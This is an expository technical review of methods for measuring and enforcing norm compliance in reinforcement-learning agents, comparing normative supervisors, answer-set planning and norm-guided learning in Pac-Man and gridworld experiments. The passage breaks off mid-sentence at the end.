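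The result depends only on the labels and the action, so Neufeld could compute it in advance for every combination and store it in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds for the merchant, and using it cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from about 4.5 seconds to 0.02. Each additional label that the norms mention doubles the size of the table.

Neufeld's algorithm has no access to the past, so it can't check deadlines. Automata can, but they don't reason with constitutive norms, so whoever writes the formula must work out by hand what counts as what. An experimenter whose norm base contains both deadlines and constitutive norms has to combine the two approaches or accept that either one alone will miss some violations.

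The same paper's expected non-compliance count is easy to confuse with this one. It scores each step 0 or 1, however many norms the agent breaks, and discounts later steps. With γ = 0.9, the merchant's three steps in danger add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, whether it fights or surrenders. Alcaraz reads a learned value of −n as n violations, but that is correct only if there is no discounting and the agent never breaks two norms at once.

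### Forced violations

An experimenter can find the number of forced violations in a state by running the algorithm on every action available there and taking the lowest count. Any violations the agent commits beyond that number are avoidable. If the lowest count is above zero, the agent is in what Neufeld calls a normative deadlock. For the merchant under attack, unloading gives 1 and fighting gives 2, so a merchant that fights commits one forced violation and one avoidable one. Over the whole journey, three of its four violations are forced.

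Subtracting those three and reporting the rest would be a mistake. Standing in a dangerous cell violates the norm whatever the merchant does there, so this test classes every such violation as forced, even if the merchant made the decision that mattered one step earlier by walking in on purpose. The test works better for norms about actions. When Pac-Man moves onto a scared ghost, the move itself is the violation, and the experimenter can check whether another move would have avoided it.

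For norms about places, a better reference is the lowest violation count that any route could achieve. If the merchant's map makes one step in danger unavoidable, a merchant that spends three steps there and fights once has two more danger violations than necessary, plus one violation for fighting.

The route with the fewest violations may include a deliberate one. Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) point out that an agent may violate a norm now to avoid a more serious violation later. Neufeld built a merchant map with four dangerous areas to test this. After the first area, the merchant can either enter the second and commit no further violations, or go round it and be unable to avoid two more. The trained merchant enters the second area. Counting violations over the whole journey favours this choice, whereas counting only the dangerous areas that the merchant could have declined to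 enter would penalise it.

### The cost of suspending a norm

Instead of counting breaches, one can ask how much of a history an observer would have to ignore for the rest of it to comply. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, took this approach with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot whose norms conflict. Each norm has a weight. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The violation cost of a history is the discounted sum of these payments:

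γ⁰c₀ + γ¹c₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step t. Even a norm of the form "always p" therefore survives a failure, since the robot pays for the bad step and the norm applies again from the next one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting people who are talking, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 to preventing injury to humans. In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting suspends the cleaning norm for three steps, which gives a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 with the discount factor of 0.99. Vacuuming gives a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and the human has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step gives an expected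 penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up even though this damages the robot.

When the robot can warn the human instead, it does so, even though it will probably interrupt a phone call, and then leaves the glass where it is for ever. The cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 103.96

where 0.8 is the chance that the human is still on the phone. The second term is the cost of never meeting the cleaning norm again. Discounting caps this endless violation at 100. With γ = 0.995, the cap would be 200 and the total 203.98, which is more than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot's choice depends on a technical parameter that has nothing to do with glass or phone calls.

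Discounting can also favour delaying violations. With γ = 0.9, two violations that occur seven and eight steps from now count as 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91, less than one violation now. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether later violations should weigh less. They adopted discounting to keep the total for an infinite history finite, and the alternatives they consider also have faults. For example, averaging over an endless future gives any temporary violation a weight of zero. Experiments with short episodes don't need discounting, and a plain sum is easier to interpret.

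Suspension and resetting can give very different results. Suppose a passenger is buckled when the seat-belt sign lights up but then unbuckles for 20 steps. Resetting counts 20 violations. Under the suspension method, suspending the norm at the one step when the sign lit up is enough, because the automaton then never registers that the duty began. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent reconsiders its past suspensions after each step and keeps the combination with the lowest total weight, so the undiscounted total here is a single weight. Suspension therefore measures the minimum needed to excuse a history, which may be far below the number of steps spent in breach.

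A raw cost also does not show how much an agent would have incurred by accident. To infer norms from observed behaviour, *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* subtracts the expected violation cost of a policy that acts at random. This comparison suits norm inference, but it would be a poor way to judge an agent with a task. For example, the supervised hungry Pac-Man would look worse than chance because it ate more ghosts than the random one.

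### Permissions that cancel a violation

The two ways of counting treat exceptions differently. In Neufeld's algorithm, a permission stops the prover from deriving the obligation, so no violation arises. With automata, the prohibition's formula becomes true anyway, and a second formula has to cancel it. For the rule that a merchant may extract wood only when it carries none, the formulas are

◇(tree ∧ extract), with a penalty of 100

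◇(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood), with a refund of 100

The first piece of wood changes the merchant's reward by −100 + 100 = 0, and a second piece changes it by −100. An experimenter who counted only how often the first formula came true would report one violation for a merchant that obeyed the rule. The correct count subtracts the number of times the merchant used its permission. The refund must equal the penalty, since a larger refund would reward the merchant for using its permission.

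Permitted acts are worth reporting separately, because an agent that never uses a permission may be giving up reward needlessly. The 2026 Pac-Man study does this for a vegetarian Pac-Man that may eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the reverse of the earlier arrangement. For one unguided agent, the study lists 1.8540 vegetarian violations and 1.8540 uses of the permission per game, and 3.7116 ghosts eaten in total. The counts for two randomly moving ghosts are unlikely to match to four decimal places, and they add up to 3.7080, not 3.7116. The other unguided agents show the same pattern, so one of the two columns may be a copy of the other. The error, if it is one, is too small to affect any conclusion, but checking that permitted and forbidden acts add up to the total is an easy way to catch larger errors.

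### Violations during and after training

A Q-learning agent discovers a penalty by incurring it, and some of its exploratory moves will break norms. Violations during training therefore measure the harm done while learning. Violations after training measure how well the resulting policy follows norms, and an agent can do well on this measure even if it did badly on the first, or the reverse.

Published comparisons mostly count violations by finished policies, which is reasonable when the violations affect only simulated ghosts. The 2026 study also leaves out violations during training. To choose its penalties, it first tried 100 settings for each norm base and trained five policies for each setting. For the vegan norm base, at 2.5 million steps per policy, this took 1.25 billion training steps, and the reported results include none of the violations committed during them. Because the best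 result of a search is partly luck, Neufeld and colleagues then trained new policies with the chosen penalties and reported the results for those.

A robot that learns on a real pavement could commit more violations during training than in all its later operation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot avoids these training violations because it works out its policy before it moves. This requires knowing in advance the exact probability of every outcome of every action, and Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that an agent rarely knows this in practice.

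## Checking each action against the norms

The normative supervisor needs much less advance knowledge than Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot. It works with an agent that has already learned its task. Before the agent chooses a move, the supervisor checks those available in the current state against the norm base and removes the forbidden ones. Neufeld and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for vegan Pac-Man and ran their main tests in 2022. In those tests it removed nearly all the avoidable violations, but it could not steer Pac-Man away from positions where a violation becomes unavoidable.

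### From a game state to a list of permitted moves

On every turn, the supervisor receives Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether each ghost is scared, and the moves the walls don't block. A translator converts these into facts in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which new information can overturn a conclusion. The norms become rules of three strengths. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless something stronger opposes it. A defeater proves nothing by itself and can only block a defeasible rule, not a strict one, which makes it a convenient way to write a permission. For example, if a defeasible rule forbids parking on Sundays and a defeater covers residents, a resident may park on a Sunday.

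The theorem prover SPINdle derives that p is obligatory if it finds an applicable rule for p and can show that each rule against p either has unmet conditions or is overridden by a higher-ranked rule for p. So when two conflicting norms have equal rank, neither obligation follows.

The ban on eating ghosts must also be connected to the five moves Pac-Man can make. Neufeld and colleagues do this by turning "moving north counts as eating a ghost" into the rule that if a scared ghost is within reach to the north and eating it is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden.

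Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, a scared ghost is in column 2, row 5, and the walls leave Pac-Man the choices North, East and Stop. The supervisor works as follows:

1. The translator lists the facts, namely the two positions and that the ghost is scared.
2. It generates the rules that matter in this state. One of them classes a ghost at (2, 5) as within reach to the north, because that cell is one step from (2, 4), where North would take Pac-Man.
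3. SPINdle derives the ban on eating the ghost and, from it, a ban on North. The ghost is three steps from the cell to the east and two from Pac-Man's own cell, so nothing forbids East or Stop.
4. The supervisor deletes North and returns East and Stop.
5. The trained policy picks whichever of the two has the higher learned value. If the values are 620 for North, 590 for East and 570 for Stop, Pac-Man goes east.

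If the norms made one move obligatory, the supervisor would return only that move. Generating rules only for the current state keeps the theory small. It rarely exceeded 50 rules in the vegan tests, and SPINdle processed it on an ordinary laptop in 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most.

An experimenter can change the norms without retraining the agent. Neufeld and colleagues turned the vegan norm base into the vegetarian one by deleting the rule against eating orange ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the supervised vegetarian agent ate an average of 0.79 orange ghosts per game, almost as many as the 0.87 eaten by the same kind of agent without a supervisor.

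### Choosing the lesser evil

Sometimes the norms forbid every available move. The supervisor then tests each move in turn by adding the assumption that this move is obligatory and running the prover again. SPINdle's log shows which rules applied and which the assumption defeated, and the supervisor computes

score = rules applied − rules defeated

It ignores rules whose conditions are not met. It then returns the highest-scoring move, or all the top-scoring moves if there is a tie, and the policy chooses among those. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who studied conflicting commands in the Vedas and held that one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

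Neufeld and colleagues took an example from the log of a vegan game. One scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and another is around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop. Going east takes it into the first ghost's cell, stopping leaves it beside that ghost, and going west brings it within a step of the other. Five prohibitions are in force, one against eating each ghost and one against each move. Assuming that West is obligatory defeats the ban on West and leaves the other four in place, so West scores 4 − 1 = 3. East and Stop score the same. (The rules about which ghost is within reach apply whatever Pac-Man does, so they add the same amount to all three scores.) The policy can therefore choose any of the three moves.

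The result changes when the norm base includes the duty to stand still if Pac-Man eats a ghost. Going east or west now violates both the vegan norm and this contrary-to-duty obligation, while stopping violates only the vegan norm, so the supervisor returns only Stop. To get this result, Neufeld and colleagues had to rewrite the link between moving and eating so that an obligation to go west implies an obligation to eat the ghost there, and rank this rule above the vegan norm. The supervisor can therefore handle duties that follow a violation, but only if someone translates the norms with such duties in mind.

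One weakness of the score is that it depends on how the norms are written, since a norm split into two rules can count twice. It also ignores probability. In the logged example, the three moves tie even though they may not be equally likely to end with Pac-Man eating a ghost. The policy then breaks the tie, and it may value each ghost at 200 points. Neufeld and colleagues noted in 2021 that a trapped Pac-Man eats whichever ghost its policy favours.

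Scoring the moves took 45.6 milliseconds on average, about 40 times as long as an ordinary check, but the supervisor rarely had to do it. Whenever it did, it also saved a report with the game state and the available moves. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to work out why the remaining violations happened.

### Which positions force a violation

Only corridors, corners and dead ends can force a violation of the vegan norm. The proof starts from the fact that the norm base contains only prohibitions. Prohibitions cannot contradict one another, so the list of permitted moves can be empty only if every available move is prohibited.

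Stop is always available, and a scared ghost blocks it only by being next to Pac-Man. The rest depends on how many directions the walls leave open:

| Open directions | Where this happens | Can two ghosts block every move? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Dead end | Yes, one ghost at the entrance blocks both the exit and Stop |
| Two | Corridor or corner | Yes, with an adjacent ghost on one side and another within two cells on the other |
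| Three or four | Junction | No, according to the proof, because there are more directions than ghosts |

The last row needs an extra condition because it assumes that each ghost blocks only one direction. Under the supervisor's cautious definition, a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man can block two. For example, a ghost to the northeast is one step from both the cell to the north and the cell to the east. If the other ghost is next to Pac-Man on the west, Pac-Man has no permitted move at a junction open to the north, east and west. This can happen only where the diagonal cell is also open, forming an open square of four cells. The proof therefore holds wherever the corridors are one cell wide, but it may not hold in open areas. This probably has little effect on the results, since the reports contained no such case.

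### Results over 1,000 games

Neufeld and colleagues added the supervisor to the three norm-blind Pac-Man agents described earlier and had each play 1,000 games under the vegan norm base. The arrows run from results without the supervisor to results with it:

| Policy | Ghosts eaten per game | Reduction | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1.74 → 0.043 | 97.5% | 90.9% → 90.7% | 1,608 → 1,210 |
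| Safe | 0.067 → 0.02 | 70% | 90.5% → 91.4% | 1,208 → 1,217 |
| Random | 0.014 → 0.003 | 79% | 0% → 0% | −445 → −449 |

The supervisor can remove only avoidable violations, and the safe agent committed far fewer of them than the hungry agent. This explains the smaller percentage reduction for the safe agent, which does not mean the supervisor worked worse on it. Over 1,000 games, the supervisor prevented the hungry agent from eating about 1,700 ghosts and the safe agent from eating 47. The safe agent ate fewer ghosts than the hungry one both with and without the supervisor.

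The supervised hungry agent still ate twice as many ghosts as the supervised safe one. Its policy sends it towards scared ghosts, so it probably gets trapped between them more often, and it may also break ties in favour of eating one.

The hungry agent's average score fell by 398 points, or 25 per cent. Eating 1.7 fewer ghosts at 200 points each accounts for about 339 of these. The win rate hardly changed, so the agent probably lost most of the other 58 or so points by making extra moves, each of which deducts a point. The safe agent's win rate rose by almost a percentage point, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in samples of 1,000 games.

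In the 2021 tests, the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts in 100 games. At the later rate of 0.043 per game, it would have eaten about four on average, and the chance of eating none would be roughly 1 in 70 if each ghost eaten is an independent event. The 2021 agents had trained for 100 games rather than 250, which may have contributed to the difference. Either way, 100 games without a violation is weak evidence that an agent never breaks a norm.

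In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues trained their Pac-Man agent to comply with norms instead of filtering its moves. The agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game, within the range of the supervised agents, and scored 1,268.5 on average, about 50 points more than they did. But Noothigattu and colleagues' norm-blind agent also scored about 70 points more than the hungry agent, so the comparison does not show that training works better than filtering.

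### No violations and almost no wins

Neufeld and colleagues extended the vegan norm base to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. A "cautious" norm base declared the two cells with power pellets dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them. The "over-cautious" one closed off regions of three by four cells that contained some of the food needed to win. Both supervised agents complied perfectly, eating no ghosts in 1,000 games. The cautious agent won 13.9 per cent of its games with an average score of 28, and the over-cautious agent won none and averaged −175.

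The cautious agent could have won, since clearing the maze does not require eating the power pellets. Its best game scored 1,340 points. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for its poor record. First, forbidden cells act as walls, which creates four more places where ghosts can trap Pac-Man, and the supervisor blocks these cells even when entering one would save Pac-Man's life. Second, the policy does not take the supervisor into account.

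In Q-learning, each estimate assumes that the agent will take the best move in the next state, even if the supervisor will forbid it. Suppose Pac-Man is next to a power pellet, and the best route, worth V, runs through the pellet's cell. The supervisor forbids moving there. Stopping has an estimated value of −1 + γV, because the estimate assumes that Pac-Man will take the route on the next turn. Stepping back and returning has an estimated value of −1 + γ(−1 + γV), which is lower when V is positive. Unless another route is nearly as good, Pac-Man stops. It faces the same choice on the next turn, so it stays put until a ghost's movement changes the values or a ghost eats it.

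For the same reason, the supervisor cannot keep an agent out of a dead end. Each step into it is permitted, and the violation becomes unavoidable only when a scared ghost arrives at the entrance. Neufeld and colleagues used the reports to find these dangerous spots, then added a norm against the vegetarian Pac-Man entering them when a ghost was near. This narrow rule did no measurable harm. Over 1,000 games, the agent won 90.1 per cent with it and 89.3 per cent without it, and ate no blue ghosts in either case. But somebody has to identify and describe each trap in advance, and Neufeld and colleagues accept that this will not always be possible.

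Neufeld and colleagues found a further reason to bring norms into training when they tested two other norm bases. Under the first, a Pac-Man that has eaten a ghost may eat any others for the rest of the game; under the second, it may eat only more of the same colour. The supervisor had to record past violations to apply either rule. Over 1,000 games, the first agent committed 55 violations but ate 97 ghosts, and the second committed 57 and ate 68. The ordinary vegan agent ate 43, all of them violations. Neufeld and colleagues think that these agents learned from the rewards for permitted ghosts to get into situations where they had to eat one. The explanation is plausible, but a gap of 12 or 14 violations may be chance, because the difference between two counts of this size has a standard error of about 10.

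*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* follows the suggestion by using the supervisor during training. Other researchers kept the trained policy and let the checker look ahead.

### Planning several moves ahead

Several of these later systems replace the theorem prover with answer-set programming. A programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver finds the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them all. A weak constraint may be broken for a stated penalty, which suits norms because an agent may have to break one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses such a program to forbid the same kinds of Pac-Man moves as the supervisor. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) rebuilds the supervisor on an answer-set solver, partly because related software can explain the solver's conclusions.

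Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the solver to plan. They call the result a policy fix, which is a change to a trained policy that minimises

the maximum, over all possible futures, of the total penalty for violations.

The fix therefore guards against the worst the ghosts could do. Among policies with the same worst case, Adam and Eiter prefer the one closest to the original policy's ranking of moves. Finding a full fix is too slow during a game, so they limit the plan to the next k moves.

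One part of the program proposes a plan of k moves. A second part checks whether any series of ghost moves would make the plan violate a norm, and rejects the plan if so. If each of two ghosts has up to four moves per turn, a six-move plan faces as many as 16⁶, or about 17 million, combinations. To save time, the program describes only the cells within a radius r of the agent. By default, the agent makes the first move of the plan and then plans again.

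When a scared ghost is nearby, Pac-Man may have no plan that avoids a violation whatever the ghost does. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter therefore allow plans to contain violations, but weight them more heavily than rewards and penalise early violations more than late ones. Planning only one move ahead would let Pac-Man step into a dead end, whereas a longer plan can account for a ghost that might reach the entrance before Pac-Man gets out.

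They ran 1,000 games per setting with a hungry Pac-Man under the vegan norm. These are the results for r = 5:

| Look-ahead | Two ghosts: eaten per game | Two ghosts: games won | Four ghosts: eaten per game | Four ghosts: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy fix | 1.65 | 92% | 2.28 | 81% |
| 1 move | 0.02 | 91% | 0.09 | 78% |
| 6 moves | 0.02 | 95% | 0.03 | 88% |

The two-ghost maze has the same dimensions as the one in the 2022 study, and Adam and Eiter note that the supervisor amounts to their method with a look-ahead of one move. Their one-move results, 0.02 to 0.05 ghosts per game depending on the radius and plan settings, are close to the supervisor's 0.043. The separate implementation is useful confirmation, although both groups work at TU Wien.

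In the two-ghost maze, looking one move ahead already prevented nearly all violations, so looking further ahead made no difference to them, though it raised the win rate. In the larger maze with four ghosts, looking further ahead cut violations by two-thirds and helped the Pac-Man agent win more often than the norm-blind one.

Planning matters more in Gardener, a grid game in which the agent must reach a target without killing living things. On grids of 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 plants, the norm-blind agent killed 11.2 plants on average. A one-move check reduced this to 6.0, and planning six moves ahead to 2.7. The one-move check removed fewer than half the violations, compared with about 99 per cent in the two-ghost Pac-Man maze. With so many walls and plants, an agent that looks only one move ahead probably often walks into places it can leave only by crossing a plant. The supervisor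 therefore succeeded in Pac-Man partly because the maze contains few traps of this kind.

Looking ahead takes time, especially when the surroundings are unpredictable. On Gardener grids with frogs that moved at random, the program took 6.5 seconds per move with six moves of look-ahead and r = 5, compared with 0.4 seconds for a one-move check. In Pac-Man, the average time per move stayed within 54 milliseconds.

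Adam and Eiter also tested the method outside games, on a simulated network router that stores recently requested content. Their norms forbade the router to keep news items for more than 10 time steps or to delete government content less than 20 steps old. The router normally deletes whatever has gone unused the longest, a fixed rule rather than a learned one. Across five scenarios, planning three steps ahead cut violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370 and of the government norm from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where government content filled the router's 18 storage places and the router had to delete some of it, so planning could not prevent every violation.

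The planner needs an abstract model of the environment, while the supervisor mostly does not. Someone must write down how Pac-Man and the ghosts can move and what happens when they meet. This is easier than supplying the exact probabilities that Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot requires, because the model only has to list what can happen. But the planner therefore gives unlikely ghost movements the same weight as likely ones. Adam and Eiter also interpret every norm as a requirement that applies at each step, so their method does not cover a duty to do something once before a deadline.

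### Teaching the corrections to a neural network

A policy fix corrects the agent's moves but does not change what it has learned, so the planner has to keep running. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) build the corrections into the policy of a deep reinforcement learning agent, which uses a neural network instead of a table of values. Lopez-Miguel describes the method as putting rule-based knowledge into the network through reinforcement learning from demonstrations, in which an agent learns from examples of good behaviour as well as from its own trial and error. The planner's corrected moves presumably serve as the examples.

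Their Pac-Man results, as Neufeld and colleagues reported them in 2026, allow a comparison between correcting a network's moves during play and teaching it the corrections:

| Method | Norm base | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 0.19 | 88% | 793 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 0.06 | 89% | 825 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 0.05 | 74% | 900 |
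| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 0.03 | 88% | 1,139 |

Teaching the agent the corrections led to fewer violations and a higher score under both norm bases. Under the vegetarian norm base, the agent improved mainly at playing the game, and its win rate rose by 14 percentage points. This fits the cautious Pac-Man's weakness, since a policy that has learned the norms no longer keeps choosing moves that a filter will remove. The comparison includes no norm-blind agent from the same experiments, so it does not show what share of violations either method prevented.

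These counts are also higher than the 0.02 ghosts per game that Adam and Eiter recorded with policy fixes, but the agents differ and the mazes may too. OFTEN-DEEPRL still requires an abstract model of the game, and it handles only norms that apply at every step. The agents that Neufeld and colleagues compared it with, which learn from penalties, have neither restriction.

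## Giving the agent a second objective

The supervisor corrects an agent's moves but leaves its training unchanged. Norm-guided reinforcement learning instead uses the same supervisor to train the agent. During training, the agent may make any move, and the supervisor then reports whether the norms forbade it. The agent keeps these reports separate from its score, so it learns two values for every move, one for the task and one for violations. Unlike Adam and Eiter's planner, this method doesn't need a model of how the ghosts can move.

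### Two tables of values

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld leaves the task reward r as it is and adds a second reward, R_N(s, a). This equals a fixed negative number p, the penalty, if the theorem prover can derive that action a is forbidden in state s. Otherwise it is 0. The agent keeps one table for the task, Q_x, and one for the norms, Q_N, and updates both after every move:

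Q_x(s, a) ← Q_x(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q_x(s′, a′) − Q_x(s, a) ]

Q_N(s, a) ← Q_N(s, a) + α [ R_N(s, a) + γ max Q_N(s′, a′) − Q_N(s, a) ]

With p = −1 and no discounting, an entry of −2 in Q_N means the agent is expected to violate the norms at two steps, even if it avoids every violation it can.

The second rule teaches the agent to avoid positions that force it to violate a norm. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and Pac-Man enters a dead end where the norms forbid every move. After Pac-Man has tried each move once, each has a value of −0.5. The next time Pac-Man steps into the dead end, the value of that step falls to 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.225, although the norms permit the step. If the norms had permitted one move in the dead end, the maximum value there would have been 0 and the value of the step would not have changed. The agent therefore does not learn to avoid positions where a violation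 is possible but not forced.

If the maximum in the task table's update covers every move, the values in Q_x are calculated as if the agent will later be free to break the norms. The cautious Pac-Man stood still next to a power pellet for this reason. Limiting the maximum to moves that the agent would choose under its norms avoids this problem. Neufeld specifies only that each table learns from its own reward.

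### Choosing between three actions

The agent now has two values for each action and needs a rule for combining them. Alcaraz gives an example with three actions:

| Action | Violation value Q_N | Task value Q_x |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Neufeld mainly relies on thresholded lexicographic selection, which ranks actions by violations first and uses the task only to break ties:

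1. Replace each violation value above a threshold C with C itself, so that all acceptable actions tie.
2. Keep the actions with the highest resulting value.
3. From these, take the action with the highest task value.

With C = −0.5, the violation values become −0.5 for a, −1 for b and −0.5 for c. Actions a and c tie, and the agent takes c because it has the higher task value. Neufeld sets C to 0, which no violation value can exceed, so the first step changes nothing and the agent takes a. With this setting, the agent always minimises expected violations, however much reward it loses.

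Alcaraz instead proposes keeping every action whose violation value is within a margin δ of the best one. A margin of 0.3 also selects c. The two rules differ when the agent can't avoid violations. If the best action has a value of −3, a threshold of −0.5 excludes every worse action, while a margin of 0.3 still allows one with a value of −3.3. The margin keeps tiny estimation errors from determining the choice, but it doesn't limit the total number of violations. It applies afresh at every step, so an agent with a margin of 1 could commit one violation after another.

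In a third method, the agent takes the action with the highest Q_x + wQ_N, where w is a weight. In the example, the sums are 10 for a, 20 − w for b and 15 − 0.2w for c. The agent chooses b if w is below 6.25, c if it is between 6.25 and 25, and a if it is above 25.

### Whether the size of the penalty matters

Penalising bad behaviour usually requires choosing the size of the penalty, p. Neufeld claims that norm-guided learning avoids this choice because the value of p is irrelevant. The proof is that multiplying p by 100 multiplies every policy's expected penalty by 100, so the policies with the lowest expected penalty stay the same. In the example, the violation values become 0, −100 and −20, and strict selection still picks a.

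The other selection rules fail this test. With a threshold of −0.5, action c is no longer acceptable and the agent switches to a. With a weighted sum and w = 1, the agent switches from b to a, because the choice depends on the product of the weight and the penalty. Using a weighted sum therefore replaces the problem of choosing p with that of choosing w. The proof also assumes that all violations carry the same penalty. If some should carry larger penalties than others, the ratio between the penalties matters under every rule. Neufeld fixed p at −1 for the experiments, so the claim is proved for strict priority but not tested experimentally.

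### Finding a sufficient weight

A weighted sum turns two objectives into a single reward, which any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) automate this conversion in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. In their running example, rubbish blocks an agent's path to work. The agent can throw it aside, which may hurt someone else, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Their ethical reward covers both violations and praiseworthy acts that no norm requires, whereas Neufeld's covers only violations.

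Rodriguez-Soto and two co-authors proved in 2021 that if an ethical policy exists, some finite weight makes every optimal policy ethical. They find the weight with convex hull value iteration, which computes the policies that are optimal for at least one weight. Suppose a, b and c in the table are complete policies. Policy a beats b once w exceeds 10 and beats c once w exceeds 25, so any weight above 25 is sufficient. A designer who guessed 12 would get c and its occasional violations. However, value iteration normally requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent seldom has.

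Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the agent can achieve its goal while always respecting the norms. The pacifist merchant can't do both, since every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. Neufeld relaxes this assumption by defining an ethical policy as one with the lowest expected penalty, so an ethical policy may still violate norms. The 2024 paper renames such policies "maximally compliant", which is more accurate.

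### Results in two Pac-Man mazes

Neufeld first tested norm-guided learning in a maze of five by three cells, with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost. The norm base never mentions a ban on eating ghosts. It requires Pac-Man to be benevolent, and adds that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives the ban from these norms. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games:

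| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Norm-guided | 0.142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Task reward only, with supervisor | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
| Norm-guided, with supervisor | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448 |

Norm-guided learning removed 83 per cent of the violations and lowered the score only slightly. The agent lost about 142 points per game by eating fewer ghosts but gained roughly 135 by winning more often, probably because it no longer chased ghosts. The supervisor alone removed every violation but made the agent play much worse. Combining the two methods produced the most wins and the highest score, with a single violation that occurred because Pac-Man and the ghost reached the power pellet together.

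The supervisor can prevent only avoidable violations, so nearly all of the norm-guided agent's 142 violations must have been avoidable. A likely cause is the starting value of the norm table. Such tables usually start at 0, which is also the best possible violation value, so a forbidden move the agent has never tried in a rare position looks compliant.

Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained the agent again. It ate 0.851 ghosts per game, exactly as many as the agent with only a task reward. Most of the comparisons described earlier lack this useful control. The permitted agent had the same second table and training as the norm-guided one, so the norms themselves caused the norm-guided agent to eat fewer ghosts. The exact match also suggests that the tests reused the same random ghost movements, so the identical figures that Neufeld reports for strict selection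 and weighted sums are better read as one result than as two independent ones.

The full-sized maze has too many states for a table. Neufeld therefore estimated each value as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ghosts within one step, and trained the agents for 300 games. The norm-guided agents in these results combined their two estimates with a weight:

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
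|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.669 | 90.8% | 1,546 |
| Norm-guided | 0.034 | 91.9% | 1,228 |
| Task reward only, with supervisor | 0.043 | 91.1% | 1,216 |
| Norm-guided, with supervisor | 0.021 | 90.4% | 1,204 |

Norm-guided learning cut violations by 98 per cent and the score by about a fifth, much as the supervisor did. Neufeld concludes that norm-guided learning works better than the supervisor, but the difference between 34 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games and the supervisor's 43 could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that combining the two works better than the supervisor alone, since the combination reduced the number to 21.

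Strict selection failed in this maze because Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate anything. When values are stored in a table, many moves have a violation value of exactly 0, and the agent chooses between them by task value. Values estimated from features rarely tie exactly, so a tiny difference in expected violations can outweigh any amount of food. A small tolerance, such as Alcaraz's margin, might have got Pac-Man moving, but Neufeld did not test one.

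The features also limit which norms an agent can learn. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, it kept avoiding both because its features did not distinguish colours. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game but also 0.020 orange ones. An agent with the supervisor but no norm-guided training ate no orange ghosts, because the supervisor reads the colours directly.

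Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to solve the scaling problem by combining strict priorities with deep neural networks. His agents complied with the norms and won most of their games in a miniature maze, but did not do as well in a more complex one.

### Flagging violations and counting them

The 2022 method only flags an action as forbidden or not, so it cannot teach contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose a robot must stop at a crossing, and if it doesn't stop, it must sound its horn. It can perform one action at a time, and its brakes have failed, so it can only sound the horn or accelerate. The duty to stop implies a ban on every other action. That ban follows from a strict rule, so it defeats the weaker duty to sound the horn. Both remaining actions are forbidden and receive the same penalty, so the agent picks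 whichever earns more reward.

Neufeld demonstrated this failure in 2024 with the pacifist merchant. When trained with flags alone, the merchant took the correct route: it entered the dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the second. But when bandits attacked, it fought them and kept its goods. Fighting and unloading both happen in a dangerous cell, so they received the same penalty, and fighting was better for the task.

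To correct this, Neufeld used the number of violations that the prover finds at each step. The agent now chooses in three stages:

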